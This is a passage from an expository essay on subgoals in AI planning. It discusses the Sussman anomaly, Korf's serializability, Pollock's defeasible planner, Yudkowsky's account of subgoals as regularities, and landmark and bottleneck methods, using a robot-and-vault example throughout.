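Suppose a planner has reached state 5, with the robot in the Hall and the door unlocked, and tries Go to Closet. The only action in the resulting state is Return to Hall, which leads back to a state already on the path, so the planner goes back to its choice in state 5 and tries Enter Vault instead. The detour used some computation, but the robot hasn't moved. The robot can't always backtrack during execution. If the key snaps in the lock, the robot can make a new plan, but it can't return to the state in which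 the key was whole.

A planner can also reduce backtracking by making fewer choices early, an approach known as least-commitment planning. If a planner puts unrelated steps in an arbitrary order, that order may later cause a conflict, and the planner then has to backtrack and try another. It can instead leave the steps unordered until it has a reason to order them. The philosopher John Pollock, who discussed the approach in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998), thought this was useful during execution as well. A plan for baking bread includes turning on the oven and getting the flour from the cabinet, and the cook can start with whichever is nearer. Least-commitment planning isn't always faster, because the gain depends on the search strategy and the structure of the problem.

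### What subgoals save

Simon's planning islands save more search as the plan gets longer. With three choices at each step and an island every three steps, a 12-step search shrinks from 3¹² = 531,441 sequences to four searches of 3³ = 27 sequences each, or 108 in all. A 24-step search shrinks from about 282 billion sequences to 216.

Dividing the search makes it grow linearly with the length of the plan instead of exponentially. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* includes a proof that hierarchical planning can achieve this kind of reduction, and a set of assumptions sufficient to guarantee it.

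The main assumption in the example is that the four searches are independent. The planner examines only 4 × 27 = 108 sequences because it never has to reconsider an earlier segment. If a solution to the first segment can prevent a solution to the fourth, the planner may have to try every combination, which is 27 × 27 × 27 × 27 = 531,441 again. In the worst case, backtracking across subgoals eliminates the whole saving. Not knowing the right order is much less serious. Four subgoals have 24 possible orders, and trying them all would mean examining only 24 × 108 = 2,592 sequences.

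Korf called a set of subgoals serializable if a planner can satisfy them in some order without ever violating one it has already satisfied. Means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver, requires serializable subgoals.

"Have the key", "have the door unlocked" and "be in the Vault" are serializable in that order, because the robot never puts the key down and can't lock the door again. The number of unmet subgoals goes 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 over the five-action plan, never rising. The order matters more when the robot must finish in the Closet with the door unlocked. It should unlock the door first, because going to the Closet first satisfies that half of the goal immediately but forces the robot to leave again to unlock the door.

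The Rubik's Cube has no such order for its natural subgoals, such as getting each piece into its place. Every published solution Korf knew of disturbed correctly placed pieces, at least temporarily, to place the others. People do this with memorised sequences of moves that restore the disturbed pieces by the end. Korf's program learned such sequences as macro-operators.

Korf noted two trivial exceptions. A single subgoal, "solve the cube", is serializable because there is no other subgoal for it to conflict with. The series "get one move closer, then one move closer again" is also serializable, but a planner can't recognise a state that is one move closer without an exhaustive search or an exhaustive table. A subgoal saves work only if the planner can check whether a state achieves it without much computation or memory.

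### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known failure of independent subgoals is named after Gerald Sussman. It appears in his 1973 thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, about a problem-solving program called HACKER. The problem has three blocks, A, B and C. At the start, C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

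The shortest solution has three moves: put C on the table, put B onto C, and put A onto B. A planner can't find this solution if it makes a plan for one half of the goal and then appends a plan for the other half.

Suppose the planner starts with "A on B". Since C is on top of A, it moves C to the table and then A onto B, which satisfies the first subgoal. To put B onto C, it first has to take A off B, so it moves A to the table and then B onto C. This satisfies the second subgoal but undoes the first.

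Suppose the planner starts with "B on C" instead. Nothing is on top of either block, so one move is enough, but the result is a single stack with B on C and C on A. To achieve "A on B", the planner now needs to move A, which is at the bottom. It moves B to the table, then C, and then puts A onto B. Now "A on B" is true, but "B on C" is false. If the planner kept redoing whichever subgoal it had lost, it would succeed after five moves if it started with "A on B" and seven if it started with "B on C".

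Counting satisfied subgoals leads the planner into the second of these failures, because moving B onto C satisfies half the goal immediately, while the correct first move, C to the table, satisfies none of it. Delete relaxation favors the correct move. The relaxed problem needs two more moves after C goes to the table, but three after B goes onto C, because the planner still has to uncover A. A hill-climber using this estimate takes the correct three moves without backtracking.

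The anomaly is therefore not a hard search problem, and *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* supports this with a more general result. Finding some plan for stacking blocks is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, and the difficulty comes from what the paper calls deadlocks, not from one subgoal undoing another. For example, if A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B, then A and C are in each other's way, and one of them has to make an extra move to the table. When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to choose the fewest blocks to move aside. When there are no deadlocks, as in the Sussman anomaly, a simple hill-climbing strategy finds the shortest plan in time at most proportional to the cube of the problem's size.

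Korf called the conflict an artifact of how the goal had been divided into subgoals, not something inherent in stacking blocks. If the planner adds the subgoal "C on the table" and works from the bottom of the stack up, it puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, and never undoes anything. This is a useful correction to the simple version of the target view, because the written goal contains only two facts, A on B and B on C. A planner that just splits that goal into its parts won't get "C on the table", the subgoal that makes the problem easy.

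Another remedy is to let the planner change the middle of a plan. Waldinger (1981), in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, proposed planning for one goal and then modifying the plan to achieve both. The plan for "A on B" is to move C to the table and then A onto B. Inserting "put B onto C" between those two moves gives the full solution.

Whether subgoals interfere with each other therefore depends partly on the planner. According to a lecture slide, *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, two subgoals are trivially serializable for a given kind of plan if every plan for one of them can be extended into a plan for both. A planner that can add moves only at the end can't build the three-move solution from the one-move plan for "B on C". A planner that can insert moves anywhere can build it by putting "C to the table" before that move and "A onto B" after it. This flexibility adds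 work, because loosely ordered plans are harder to handle. The slide recommends choosing the planner that commits most firmly while most problems remain trivially serializable.

Dividing a goal into subgoals is still often a good strategy. Lipovetzky and Geffner showed in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* that many standard test problems are provably easy when the goal is a single fact. For goals with several parts, they used a blind search, one with no estimate of the distance to the goal, both to order the subgoals and to achieve each one.

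Planning for each subgoal separately can also waste effort when no subgoal undoes another. Pérez and Veloso, in *Goal Interactions and Plan Quality*, described a machine that has to make two holes in a metal part, each of which needs three tools in turn. If the machine finishes one hole before starting the other, it has to fit a tool six times. A better plan uses each tool on both holes before changing it, so the machine fits a tool only three times. Both plans satisfy the goal condition, so that condition alone can't identify the better one, as with the longer and shorter vault plans. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to such cases, in which achieving one condition makes another easier to achieve.

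### Pollock's defeasible planner

All these remedies assume the planner can find out whether one part of a plan ruins another. Pollock argued that an agent in a complex environment often can't be sure, and he developed a version of goal regression that doesn't require certainty.

His planner works backwards from a goal using statements about what an action achieves in given circumstances. Those circumstances usually have several parts. To light a fire with a match, for example, someone needs both the match and some tinder, and probably knows no single action that provides both. The planner therefore makes a separate plan for each part and merges them.

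It also records what each step is for, using a causal link. In the vault plan, one link records that the robot takes the key so that "has key" is true when it unlocks the door. The link is at risk if another step could come between these two and make "has key" false. If a step fails during execution, the links show which later steps depended on it.

In the Sussman problem, the plan for "A on B" is to move C to the table and then A onto B, and the plan for "B on C" is to move B onto C. The merged plan contains all three moves but doesn't yet fix their order. Once A is on B, B is no longer clear and the planner can't move it, so B has to go onto C before A goes onto B. C has to go to the table before either move, because the planner can't move C once B is on it. The only order left is the correct one, which is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

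Sometimes reordering isn't enough. Suppose one part of a plan requires opening a window, and another requires papers to stay on a desk. If the wind would scatter loose papers, the planner can add a step that puts a paperweight on them. This second kind of repair, called confrontation, keeps a step but prevents the circumstances in which it would do damage.

A conventional planner can check for such conflicts before it proposes a merged plan because it has a complete table of what each action does. Pollock argued that an agent in the world has to work out many of the consequences of its actions, and may have to investigate to discover them. Even if the agent used only ordinary logical deduction, it might search forever when there is no conflict, because deduction will eventually find any conflict that exists but can't always show that none does. An agent that waited for proof that its plan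 was free of conflicts might therefore never act.

Pollock's solution was to make the inference defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to draw now but may be withdrawn later. If the agent has a plan for each part of a goal, it concludes provisionally that the merged plan will work. It then looks for conflicts, and if it finds one, it either repairs the plan or withdraws the conclusion. If it hasn't found any when the time comes to act, it carries out the plan. HACKER had worked similarly. According to Korf, it first assumed that subgoals were independent and then debugged the results. Pollock added an argument that some such assumption is unavoidable.

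He supported this with a theorem. Suppose a program can list all the true statements about what actions achieve, but no program can decide, for every statement about what actions achieve, whether it is true. Pollock proved that in this case no program can list all and only the correct pairs of problems and plans. A program can still produce a list and correct it as it goes, which is how his system, OSCAR, works. In *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (1998), he described OSCAR as reasoning about plans "rather than by running a search algorithm". OSCAR is itself a computer program, but by "search algorithm" Pollock meant a procedure that searches through possible plans and returns answers it never has to take back.

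Pollock's account avoids several common criticisms of search. The agent can start planning without complete knowledge. If it needs to know the time, it can plan to go into the next room and look at the clock, then use what it learns to continue the original plan. It can also act on a plan without first proving that the plan is safe. Pollock's rules don't require a number for the distance to the goal, so the failure of Korf's four measures isn't a direct objection to his rules.

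Other criticisms still apply. OSCAR has to find a useful statement about actions among all those it could consider, and many people would call that search. The number of possibilities can grow as quickly as before, and drawing a provisional conclusion doesn't reduce it. Pollock also said that people plan this way, but he based his description of the basic structure of such planning on what he called little more than "common sense and introspection", which is weak evidence about how people form subgoals. In his theory, as in the General Problem Solver, a subgoal is a condition that the agent derives from an earlier goal and then tries to satisfy. Anyone who thinks subgoals usually come from somewhere else would disagree with both for the same reason.

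## Yudkowsky's account of goals and subgoals in thinking

The General Problem Solver and Pollock's OSCAR both find subgoals by working backwards from a goal, and their designers thought that people do much the same. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) agreed that people sometimes do this, but argued that working backwards is only one mental process among several, depends on a great deal of earlier learning, and doesn't amount to planning by itself. He also defined subgoals as regularities, the central idea of the regularity view.

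The paper, published in print in 2007, presents a theory of how a general intelligence could work, drawn largely from human psychology. It doesn't describe a working program. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that he intended to test the theory by building a mind once the institute found the funding.

In Yudkowsky's theory, a mind has five levels, each depending on the one below. The lowest is neurons or computer code. The senses come next, followed by concepts, which the mind learns by generalising from what it senses. Thoughts combine concepts, much as sentences combine words, and deliberation is a connected series of thoughts. Yudkowsky describes the search for subgoals when discussing thoughts and defines subgoals when discussing deliberation, using the word in slightly different senses.

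### Goals and questions

In this theory, a thought is an event that changes mental imagery, which doesn't have to be visual. Someone can think about an object that costs $1,000 while knowing nothing else about it, and can add "red" to the description without picturing anything red. If they later come across an object that fits, the description attaches to it. A robot could think this way about a key it had been told about but hadn't seen.

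Yudkowsky describes a goal, in the classic sense, as abstract imagery that "wants to be true". He means that the imagery affects behaviour, because the AI chooses actions that it predicts will bring about what the imagery describes. A description that doesn't affect decisions or actions isn't a goal, even if a programmer has labelled it one. This is close to Minsky's account, but Minsky required a running process that reduces differences, while Yudkowsky requires only that the description influence what the system does.

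A question is also abstract imagery, but it mainly affects which thoughts arise. Yudkowsky calls a question a "thought magnet" and a goal an "action magnet". If the robot has the question "Where is the key?", thoughts about the key's location are more likely to come to its attention, and any location will do as an answer. The goal "have the key" leads the robot to act, and only having the key will satisfy it.

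A mind can let one question lead freely to others, but it has to be stricter about what becomes a goal, because stray actions do more harm than stray thoughts. When a question is important and hard enough, the mind may make finding the answer a goal. It can then reason about how to find out, for example by searching the rooms or asking a guard. Pollock's agent has such a goal when it plans to go into the next room and look at the clock. A classical planner never needs one, because it starts with a complete description of the world.

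### The subgoal seeker

Yudkowsky separates the processes that suggest thoughts, which he calls sequiturs, from the processes that check whether a suggestion is useful. One sequitur matches things to concepts, as when someone realises that the object under the papers is a key. The most important sequitur for planning is the "subgoal seeker". In the vault example, it would work as follows.

1. The robot has the goal "the door is unlocked".
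2. It searches for a belief about causes whose consequence matches the goal, and finds "turning the key in the lock unlocks the door".
3. It imagines the cause as an event, in which it turns the key in the lock.
4. If it confirms that this event would lead to the goal, and predicts no unacceptable side effects, the event becomes a new goal, and the search can start again from there.

This is very similar to goal regression. The subgoal is a description that the mind derives from an earlier goal and then tries to make true, as the target view holds. Yudkowsky accepts working backwards and calls it superior to an exhaustive forward search through all actions. With twenty possible actions, a mind can imagine the result of each and pick the best. But if the action is typing a string of seven lowercase letters, there are about eight billion possibilities, so the mind has to start from the string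 it wants.

A skilled typist can turn that goal straight into keystrokes, with no subgoals in between. For a novice, pressing the right key may itself be a goal. Other goals need subgoals because the desired thing is far away, like the Vault, or too abstract to act on directly. Yudkowsky's example is writing quality. A writer can choose each keystroke but can't directly set the quality of a paragraph to Shakespeare's level. The writer therefore tries to spell correctly and remove needless words, which dep
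 on word choice and, eventually, keystrokes.

These subgoals differ from the robot's because correct spelling is part of what makes a paragraph good, whereas getting the key is a step that comes before entering the Vault. Yudkowsky treats designing a bicycle in the same way, moving from "good transport" through "fast propulsion" and "pushing on the ground" to a wheel, and then to spokes and tires. The vault problem leaves out this kind of work because whoever wrote the operators has already done it. "Enter Vault" is a single action for the planner, however many motor commands it takes to get the robot through the door.

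### Subgoals as regularities

Yudkowsky's definition of a subgoal starts from the supergoal, his term for a final goal. A supergoal is a description of the events or states that the mind values in themselves. His earlier work *Creating Friendly AI* discusses where such descriptions should come from, and here he takes the supergoal as given.

The desirability of anything else depends on what the mind predicts it will lead to. He defines this in words, which in symbols come to

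$$U(e) = u(e) + \sum_f P(f \mid e)\,u(f).$$

Here $u(e)$ is the value of an event *e* in itself, *f* stands for each later event that *e* might lead to, directly or indirectly, and $P(f \mid e)$ is the predicted probability that *e* will lead to *f*. Suppose being in the Vault is worth 10 to the robot and nothing else has any value in itself. If getting the key gives the robot a 90% chance of reaching the Vault, getting the key has a total value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Yudkowsky calls this definition classical. He criticises classical AI through much of the paper, but he defends the definition because he thinks it can produce more complex behaviour than it first appears to.

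Calculating these values from scratch for every action would take far too long. Yudkowsky points out that the calculation contains regularities, which he says "are called subgoals". Suppose action A leads to B, which leads to C, and so on to the valued outcome Z. If most actions that lead to B also lead to Z, the mind can look for ways to achieve B without thinking through the rest of the chain each time. In the vault example, B could be having the key. The robot can compare ways of getting the key without reconsidering how to unlock the door or why it wants to be in the vault.

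Yudkowsky says that these regularities are subjective when viewed as part of a cognitive problem and external when viewed as part of the structure of events. Having the key lets the robot unlock the door whether or not anyone is thinking about it, which is a fact about the robot's world. The robot can also treat getting the key as a separate problem, but that is a fact about its thinking.

The general regularity view treats both goals and subgoals as regularities in successful plans. Yudkowsky applies "regularity" only to subgoals and treats the final goal as a description that the mind already has. He looks for regularities in what leads to what, and doesn't require anyone to have collected and compared successful plans. He gives no formal test for which regularities count.

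There is also some tension within the paper, because Yudkowsky treats a subgoal as a piece of imagery when he describes the subgoal seeker but as a regularity when he defines the term. These fit together most simply if the regularity explains why the imagery is useful. Aiming at "have the key" helps a robot because many ways of getting the key lead to the Vault. If each way led somewhere different, the robot could still aim at having the key, but doing so would save it no thought. On this reading, Yudkowsky agrees with the target view about what a subgoal is in the mind of someone pursuing it, and with the regularity view about what makes it a good subgoal.

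### When the regularities fail

Yudkowsky thinks that predictions of the form "E leads to F" almost never hold without exception outside pure mathematics. An earlier event therefore inherits desirability from a subgoal only when that event still leads to the final goal. Suppose keys open the Vault nine times out of ten, and the exceptions are badly cut copies. If a faulty machine in the Closet cuts only bad copies, a robot that uses it will always get a key but never get into the Vault. Using the machine then inherits no desirability from the subgoal, even though having a key is usually valuable.

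One remedy is to make the description more precise, so that "have a key" becomes "have a well-cut key". Yudkowsky calls this a descriptive constraint. It gives the mind a reason to learn concepts that distinguish things by what they cause rather than by how they look.

Side effects cause another kind of failure. An action may achieve a subgoal but destroy the reason for pursuing it. If the key hangs on an alarmed hook, taking it can set off an alarm that seals the Vault. An action may also do unrelated harm. Suppose the robot gets the key by pulling over a shelf, which breaks a vase at a value of −12. The key still contributes 9, but the total is −3, so the robot shouldn't pull over the shelf.

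Checking every possible side effect of every plan would be slow, so Yudkowsky adds what he calls global heuristics, which apply to many problems. "Margin for error" is a feature of many good plans, and a mind that knows this can favour a plan with slack without working out each time what the slack might be needed for.

Multiplying the probabilities of beliefs gives the right answer only if the beliefs are independent. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the key is in the Closet and a 50% chance that it fits the lock, multiplying gives a 25% chance of success. But if both beliefs come from the same guard, and the only doubt is whether the guard is telling the truth, they are true or false together and the chance is 50%. Yudkowsky makes this point about beliefs in general, with an example about blue objects, and it also applies to a chain of subgoals because he defines desirability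 through prediction.

Planning still differs from prediction in that it often works backwards from a goal and is comparative. If the guard would let the robot into the Vault without the key with the same 90% chance, the robot gains nothing by fetching it, since both courses have a value of 9. Wellman and Doyle's definition of a strict goal is also comparative, but it holds everything else about the outcome fixed, including whether the robot reaches the Vault. Yudkowsky lets the consequences vary, so getting the key is desirable whenever it makes reaching the Vault more likely.

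Planning also requires knowing what causes what, whereas a prediction can rely on any reliable sign. In the vault problem, the robot has the key in every reachable state where the door is unlocked, so an unlocked door is perfect evidence that it has the key. But trying to get the key by unlocking the door would be useless. STRIPS avoids this mistake because Unlock doesn't add "has key".

### The argument against classical planning

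Yudkowsky says that many classical theories of AI, especially "theorem proving" and "planning", present a simplified version of the subgoal seeker as the core algorithm of human thought. He thinks the subgoal seeker is only one component of thought, and his argument has four main premises.

- Finding a belief whose consequence matches the goal is not the same as finding an event that will lead to the goal.
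- Finding an action that leads to one goal is not the same as checking that the action is desirable overall.
- Subgoals can also come from other processes, such as reasoning forwards from the available actions.
- The search for a matching belief is feasible only because the mind has already learned concepts that capture regularities in its environment.

All four are plausible as claims about people. They count against classical planners only if the planners leave them out, and Yudkowsky doesn't examine any planner in detail. Here he cites only Newell and Simon's 1963 account of the General Problem Solver, which was 39 years old when he wrote.

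GPS distinguished a matching belief from an event that leads to the goal. Like STRIPS and planners that use goal regression, it used both an operator's preconditions and its effects. In a classical problem that is enough, because an operator always has its listed effects when its preconditions hold.

The more serious objection is to that assumption of certainty. A person who believes that striking a match lights it will be wrong about damp matches, and pattern-matching against the belief will not reveal the error. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he remarks that predictions are rarely perfect, and this would have been a better criticism of STRIPS. It applies less to planning research in general, since decision-theoretic planners already worked with uncertain outcomes.

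The premise about overall desirability exposes a weakness in GPS and STRIPS. Either program would accept a plan that broke the vase unless the user had included an unbroken vase in the goal. But planning researchers had known about side effects since at least 1973. HACKER and Pollock's planner both deal with steps that ruin the rest of the plan, though not with harm outside it. To avoid such harm, a planner needs preferences, as in Wellman and Doyle's account or in decision-theoretic planning, which is very close to what Yudkowsky recommends. His bibliography lists none of this work.

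Yudkowsky is right that subgoals can come from reasoning forwards, though not all planners that search forwards reason in the way he means. An exhaustive forward search never singles out "have the key" as worth achieving, whereas the reasoning he describes would. For example, the robot might see the key in the Closet, imagine taking it, and only then realise that it could open the Vault. GPS didn't reason this way either, though its planning method gave it a source of subgoals besides differences.

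The premise about learned concepts is the most important of the four. In Yudkowsky's theory, the mind can search its beliefs in a reasonable time because it compares concepts instead of raw images and has learned which beliefs tend to be useful in which situations. Classical planners skip this stage because a programmer has already decided that the vault problem consists of seven facts and six operators, and that the colour of the walls doesn't matter. Much of the intelligence needed to solve the problem went into that description, and a theory of thinking ought to explain how a mind arrives at it.

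But Yudkowsky goes too far when he ties feasibility to learning. A program can search the whole vault problem without having learned anything, and delete relaxation can guide a planner on larger problems. The complexity results give his view some support, since a fast planner must be exploiting some special structure in the problems it is given, though it can sometimes find that structure from the problem description alone. Korf's work on the Rubik's Cube also gives his view some support, because Korf's program did better with learned sequences of moves than with comparisons to the goal.

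Yudkowsky also contrasts human deliberation with what he calls the fixed algorithms of classical reasoning. A person who can't work out why something is so can note the puzzle and think about something else. A person who is thinking in circles, for example about the sentence "This sentence is false", may notice the repetition after a few rounds and start thinking about the circle itself. The hill-climbing robot that walks back and forth between the Hall and the Closet forever can't do this, although a program can escape that particular loop by keeping a list of the states it has visited. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI built to his own design might loop too unless it could notice unproductive thinking.

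Treating "theorem proving" and "planning" as one theory of human thought is also unfair. GPS was partly a psychological theory, and Pollock thought that people plan by regression, so the description fits both. But Nilsson and Fikes wrote STRIPS to control a robot, and they deliberately kept its theorem proving separate from its search for actions.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that a subgoal is a regularity. They concern how a mind finds and checks subgoals. A mind could use a dozen sequiturs, learn all its concepts from experience, weigh every side effect, and still represent each subgoal as a condition to satisfy. The paper supports the regularity view with its account of why a mind can work on part of a problem at a time, and that account doesn't depend on the paper's criticism of planners.

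### A later change of mind

Six years later, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) looked back on the paper with some embarrassment. He said he had thought he was writing about AI when he was really writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. After he put the draft online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that his picture of AI looked very similar to his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand it well enough. By 2008 he regarded that reply as an excuse, and wrote that people who don't understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers.

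This criticism of the five levels weakens the case that an AI must have imagery and sequiturs. It weakens them less as a description of people. The essay doesn't mention subgoals, so Yudkowsky didn't withdraw his definition of them there.

Yudkowsky became suspicious of the word "goal". He called a goal "a mentalistic object" because people who hear the word tend to imagine an agent that wants something. He preferred to speak of an optimization process, meaning any process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Human intelligence and natural selection are examples. He got the idea from another example, a device in a story he was writing. The device had no mind and worked by a physical effect. If it made sure that C happened, then B, which leads to C, had to happen first, and so did A, which leads to B.

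Nothing in this device searches for or represents A or B. On the target view it therefore has no subgoals, but someone who holds the regularity view could say that A and B are subgoals because they lie on the way to C. The device is fictional, so it isn't evidence that anything works this way, but it separates the two views more sharply than the human examples in the 2002 paper do.

When Yudkowsky described an AI as an optimization process, he kept much of the classical view. Such an AI has a model that connects possible actions to possible outcomes, and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. His 2002 definition of desirability, the part of the paper where he sided with classical AI, relies mainly on the same two elements.

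Readers of the essay argued about whether this description means anything definite. Roko imagined a world with only two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them forever. He said that this program doesn't maximise any utility function. Shane answered that it maximises a function that gives a high score to alternating between A and B. Roko replied that if a utility function can score whole histories in this way, then every agent trivially maximises one. In that case, we learn nothing about something by calling it an optimizer unless we limit which functions count.

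## How a regularity in plans can be defined and found

The regularity view becomes as trivial as the claim that every agent maximises some utility function if any shared feature of successful plans counts as a regularity. Every set of plans would then have countless regularities. For example, every successful plan for the vault leaves the walls the same colour. Yudkowsky gave no test for deciding which regularities are subgoals.

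Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning have defined regularities in plans in several ways that a computer can apply. Most wanted faster planning or learning and took no position on what a goal is, but their definitions show what the regularity view would need.

| Definition | What recurs | Example from the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark | a fact that is true at some moment in every plan that solves the problem | the robot has the key |
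| Bottleneck | a state that is common in successful runs and rare in failed ones | the robot is in the Hall and the door is unlocked |
| Macro-operator | a sequence of actions that a planner can reuse | Go to Closet, Take key, Return to Hall |
| Option | a way of acting, with conditions for starting and stopping | get the key, trying again after a failure |

### Landmarks

Richter and Westphal's paper *The LAMA Planner* (2010) credits Porteous and colleagues with introducing landmarks in 2001. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, a longer article from 2004, gave a formal definition. Suppose *I* is the starting state, *G* is the goal, and Result(*I*, ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ⟩) is the state after the first *i* actions. A fact *L* is a landmark if, for every plan ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ that ends with *G* true,

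$$L \in \text{Result}(I, \langle a_1, \ldots, a_i \rangle) \quad \text{for some } 0 \le i \le n.$$

Since *i* can be 0 or *n*, every fact that is true at the start and every fact in the goal is a landmark. If the problem has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because there is no plan that could be a counterexample.

A planner can't check whether a fact meets the definition by listing every plan, since even the vault problem has infinitely many. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, like deciding whether a plan exists. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore find only some of the landmarks, in two stages.

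The planner first works backwards from the goal to collect candidates. For each fact to be achieved, it finds the earliest actions that could make the fact true and selects any precondition they all share. In the vault problem, this follows the same chain as goal regression and gives the candidates "in Hall", "unlocked", "has key", "locked", "in Closet" and "key in Closet".

The planner then tests each candidate. To test "has key", it removes every action that adds that fact and checks whether the remaining actions can reach the goal under delete relaxation. Without Take key, the robot can only visit the Hall and the Closet, so "has key" must be a landmark.

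The test is necessary because the earliest way of achieving something may not be the only way. Hoffmann and colleagues give the example of a road map on which a traveller can get from A to D either through E or through B and C. The route through E is shorter, so E becomes a candidate. When the planner removes every move into E, it can still reach D through B and C, so it rejects E.

The method also misses some landmarks, including "C on the table", the subgoal that made the Sussman problem easy. It is a landmark because C has to end up underneath both other blocks. The planner can't prove this because it tests for landmarks as if actions never deleted facts. Under that assumption, moving C from A onto B uncovers A while B still counts as clear, so the planner can reach the goal without putting C on the table.

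It does find "nothing is on A", and it can often put landmarks in a useful order. Hoffmann and colleagues call it reasonable to achieve one landmark before another if achieving the other first would mean having to undo it and achieve it again later. In their example, a blocks problem with the same trap as Sussman's, an obvious first move satisfies half the goal but buries a block that is still needed. Their method puts uncovering that block before the obvious move.

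These orders are only advice, since in some problems no plan obeys all of them. A control program gives the landmarks to an ordinary planner as intermediate goals, a few at a time. On eight kinds of problem, this made two versions of a planner called FF consistently faster, sometimes dramatically so. Another planner, LPG, became faster on about half of those kinds. The resulting plans were usually slightly longer.

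The definition of a landmark fits the regularity view well, since it refers only to what successful plans contain. However, the method for finding landmarks works backward from a goal condition through preconditions, without using any finished plan. The control program then passes the results to a planner as targets.

### Counting over six starting states

All seven facts in the original vault problem are landmarks. Three are true at the start, and one is the goal. The other three, "in Closet", "has key" and "unlocked", become true in every plan. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish having the key from visiting the Closet, although visiting the Closet matters only because the key is there.

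Varying the starting state shows the difference. The table lists the shortest plan from each of the six reachable states that don't already satisfy the goal, and marks whether each fact is true at some point in the plan, including the start.

| Start | States on the shortest plan | Has key | Unlocked | In Hall | In Closet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
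| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 5, 6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | 7, 5, 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | | **6 of 6** | **6 of 6** | **6 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

"In Closet" drops out, as do "locked", with a total of four, and "key in Closet", with two. These totals include the starting state. Without it, the total for "in Closet" falls to two. The total for "in Hall" falls to five, because a robot that starts in state 5 goes straight into the Vault.

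The count still overstates the key's importance because it includes conditions that accompany success even when success no longer depends on them. In states 5 and 7, the door is already unlocked, so the robot no longer needs the key. It still has the key only because it needed it to unlock the door and never puts it down. Goal regression keeps only the conditions that success still depends on. Just before Enter Vault, that set is {in Hall, unlocked}, which doesn't include the key.

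Counting only the shortest plans can also mislead. On the road map, every shortest route from A to D passes through E, so E would get a perfect score even though a traveller can reach D without it. The vault doesn't have this problem, because the longer plans also contain "has key", "unlocked" and "in Hall".

### Adding a spare key

Now suppose a spare key hangs in the Hall and either key opens the door. The shortest plan has only three actions: take the spare key, unlock the door and enter the Vault. Neither "has Closet key" nor "has spare key" is a landmark any more, because the robot can use the other key. But in every plan the robot has at least one of the two keys at some point.

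This is a disjunctive landmark, one that joins several facts with "or". The basic method of Hoffmann and colleagues doesn't find it. Unlocking the door with the spare key is the earliest possibility, so "has spare key" becomes a candidate, but the planner rejects it because the robot could fetch the Closet key instead. *The LAMA Planner* mentions a 2002 method by Porteous and Cresswell that does find disjunctive landmarks.

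The person who wrote the operators could also have solved the problem by including the fact "the robot has some key", or

$$\exists k\,(\text{KEY}(k) \wedge \text{HAS}(k)).$$

Taking either key would make this true, and the basic method would find it. Whether plans share a pattern therefore depends partly on the vocabulary used to describe them. This supports Yudkowsky's premise about learned concepts, since a mind that saw the two keys as unrelated objects would not find anything about keys that all the plans shared.

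### Separating success from failure

A pattern can also appear in every successful plan and still be useless as a subgoal. Suppose each state description includes "battery charged", and the battery stays charged throughout every run. This fact holds in all six runs and is technically a landmark, but the robot doesn't need to do anything to achieve it.

Failed runs show the problem, because the battery was charged in those too. Suppose a robot starts in state 1, picks available actions at random, and stops when it enters the Vault or after seven actions. On average, five out of sixteen runs succeed. The table shows the number of runs in which each fact is true at some point.

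| Fact | Successful runs (5) | Failed runs (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charged | 5 | 11 |
| In Hall | 5 | 11 |
| In Closet | 5 | 11 |
| Has key | 5 | 9 |
| Unlocked | 5 | 3 |

Only "has key" and "unlocked" distinguish success from failure. "Has key" does so weakly, because a robot that has found the key often wanders until it runs out of time. Facts later in the plan tend to separate successful runs from failed ones better, and the goal itself, "in Vault", separates them best. The result also depends on which failures have occurred. If some of the robots had run out of power, "battery charged" would also have distinguished success from failure.

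McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, built this kind of comparison into a program that learns by trial and error. The program looks for bottlenecks, which they described informally as regions that the agent tends to visit on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones. One example is a game in which the agent has to find a key and open a door before it can continue.

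They illustrated the difficulty with two rooms joined by a doorway, on a grid 21 squares wide and 10 high. The agent spends most of its time inside the rooms, so the doorway looks unimportant if the program counts every visit, but stands out if each square is counted at most once per run. This second count is still noisy, leaves out failed runs, and is hard to use when there are very many possible states.

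McGovern and Barto therefore used a measure called diverse density, which Maron and Lozano-Pérez had developed for another kind of learning problem. Let $p_i(t)$ be the estimated probability that run *i* passed through the candidate region *t*. The measure is then

$$DD(t) = \prod_{\text{successful } i} p_i(t) \times \prod_{\text{failed } j} \bigl(1 - p_j(t)\bigr).$$

A high score means that the successful runs probably passed through the region and the failed ones probably didn't. If even one failed run certainly passed through it, the score is zero, however useful the region was to the other runs. Scoring facts this way would correctly eliminate "battery charged", but it would also eliminate "has key" in the random runs above. The scores depend heavily on what counts as a failure, which McGovern and Barto leave to whoever sets up the problem. A run might count as successful if it reaches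 the goal at all, or only if it does so within some number of steps.

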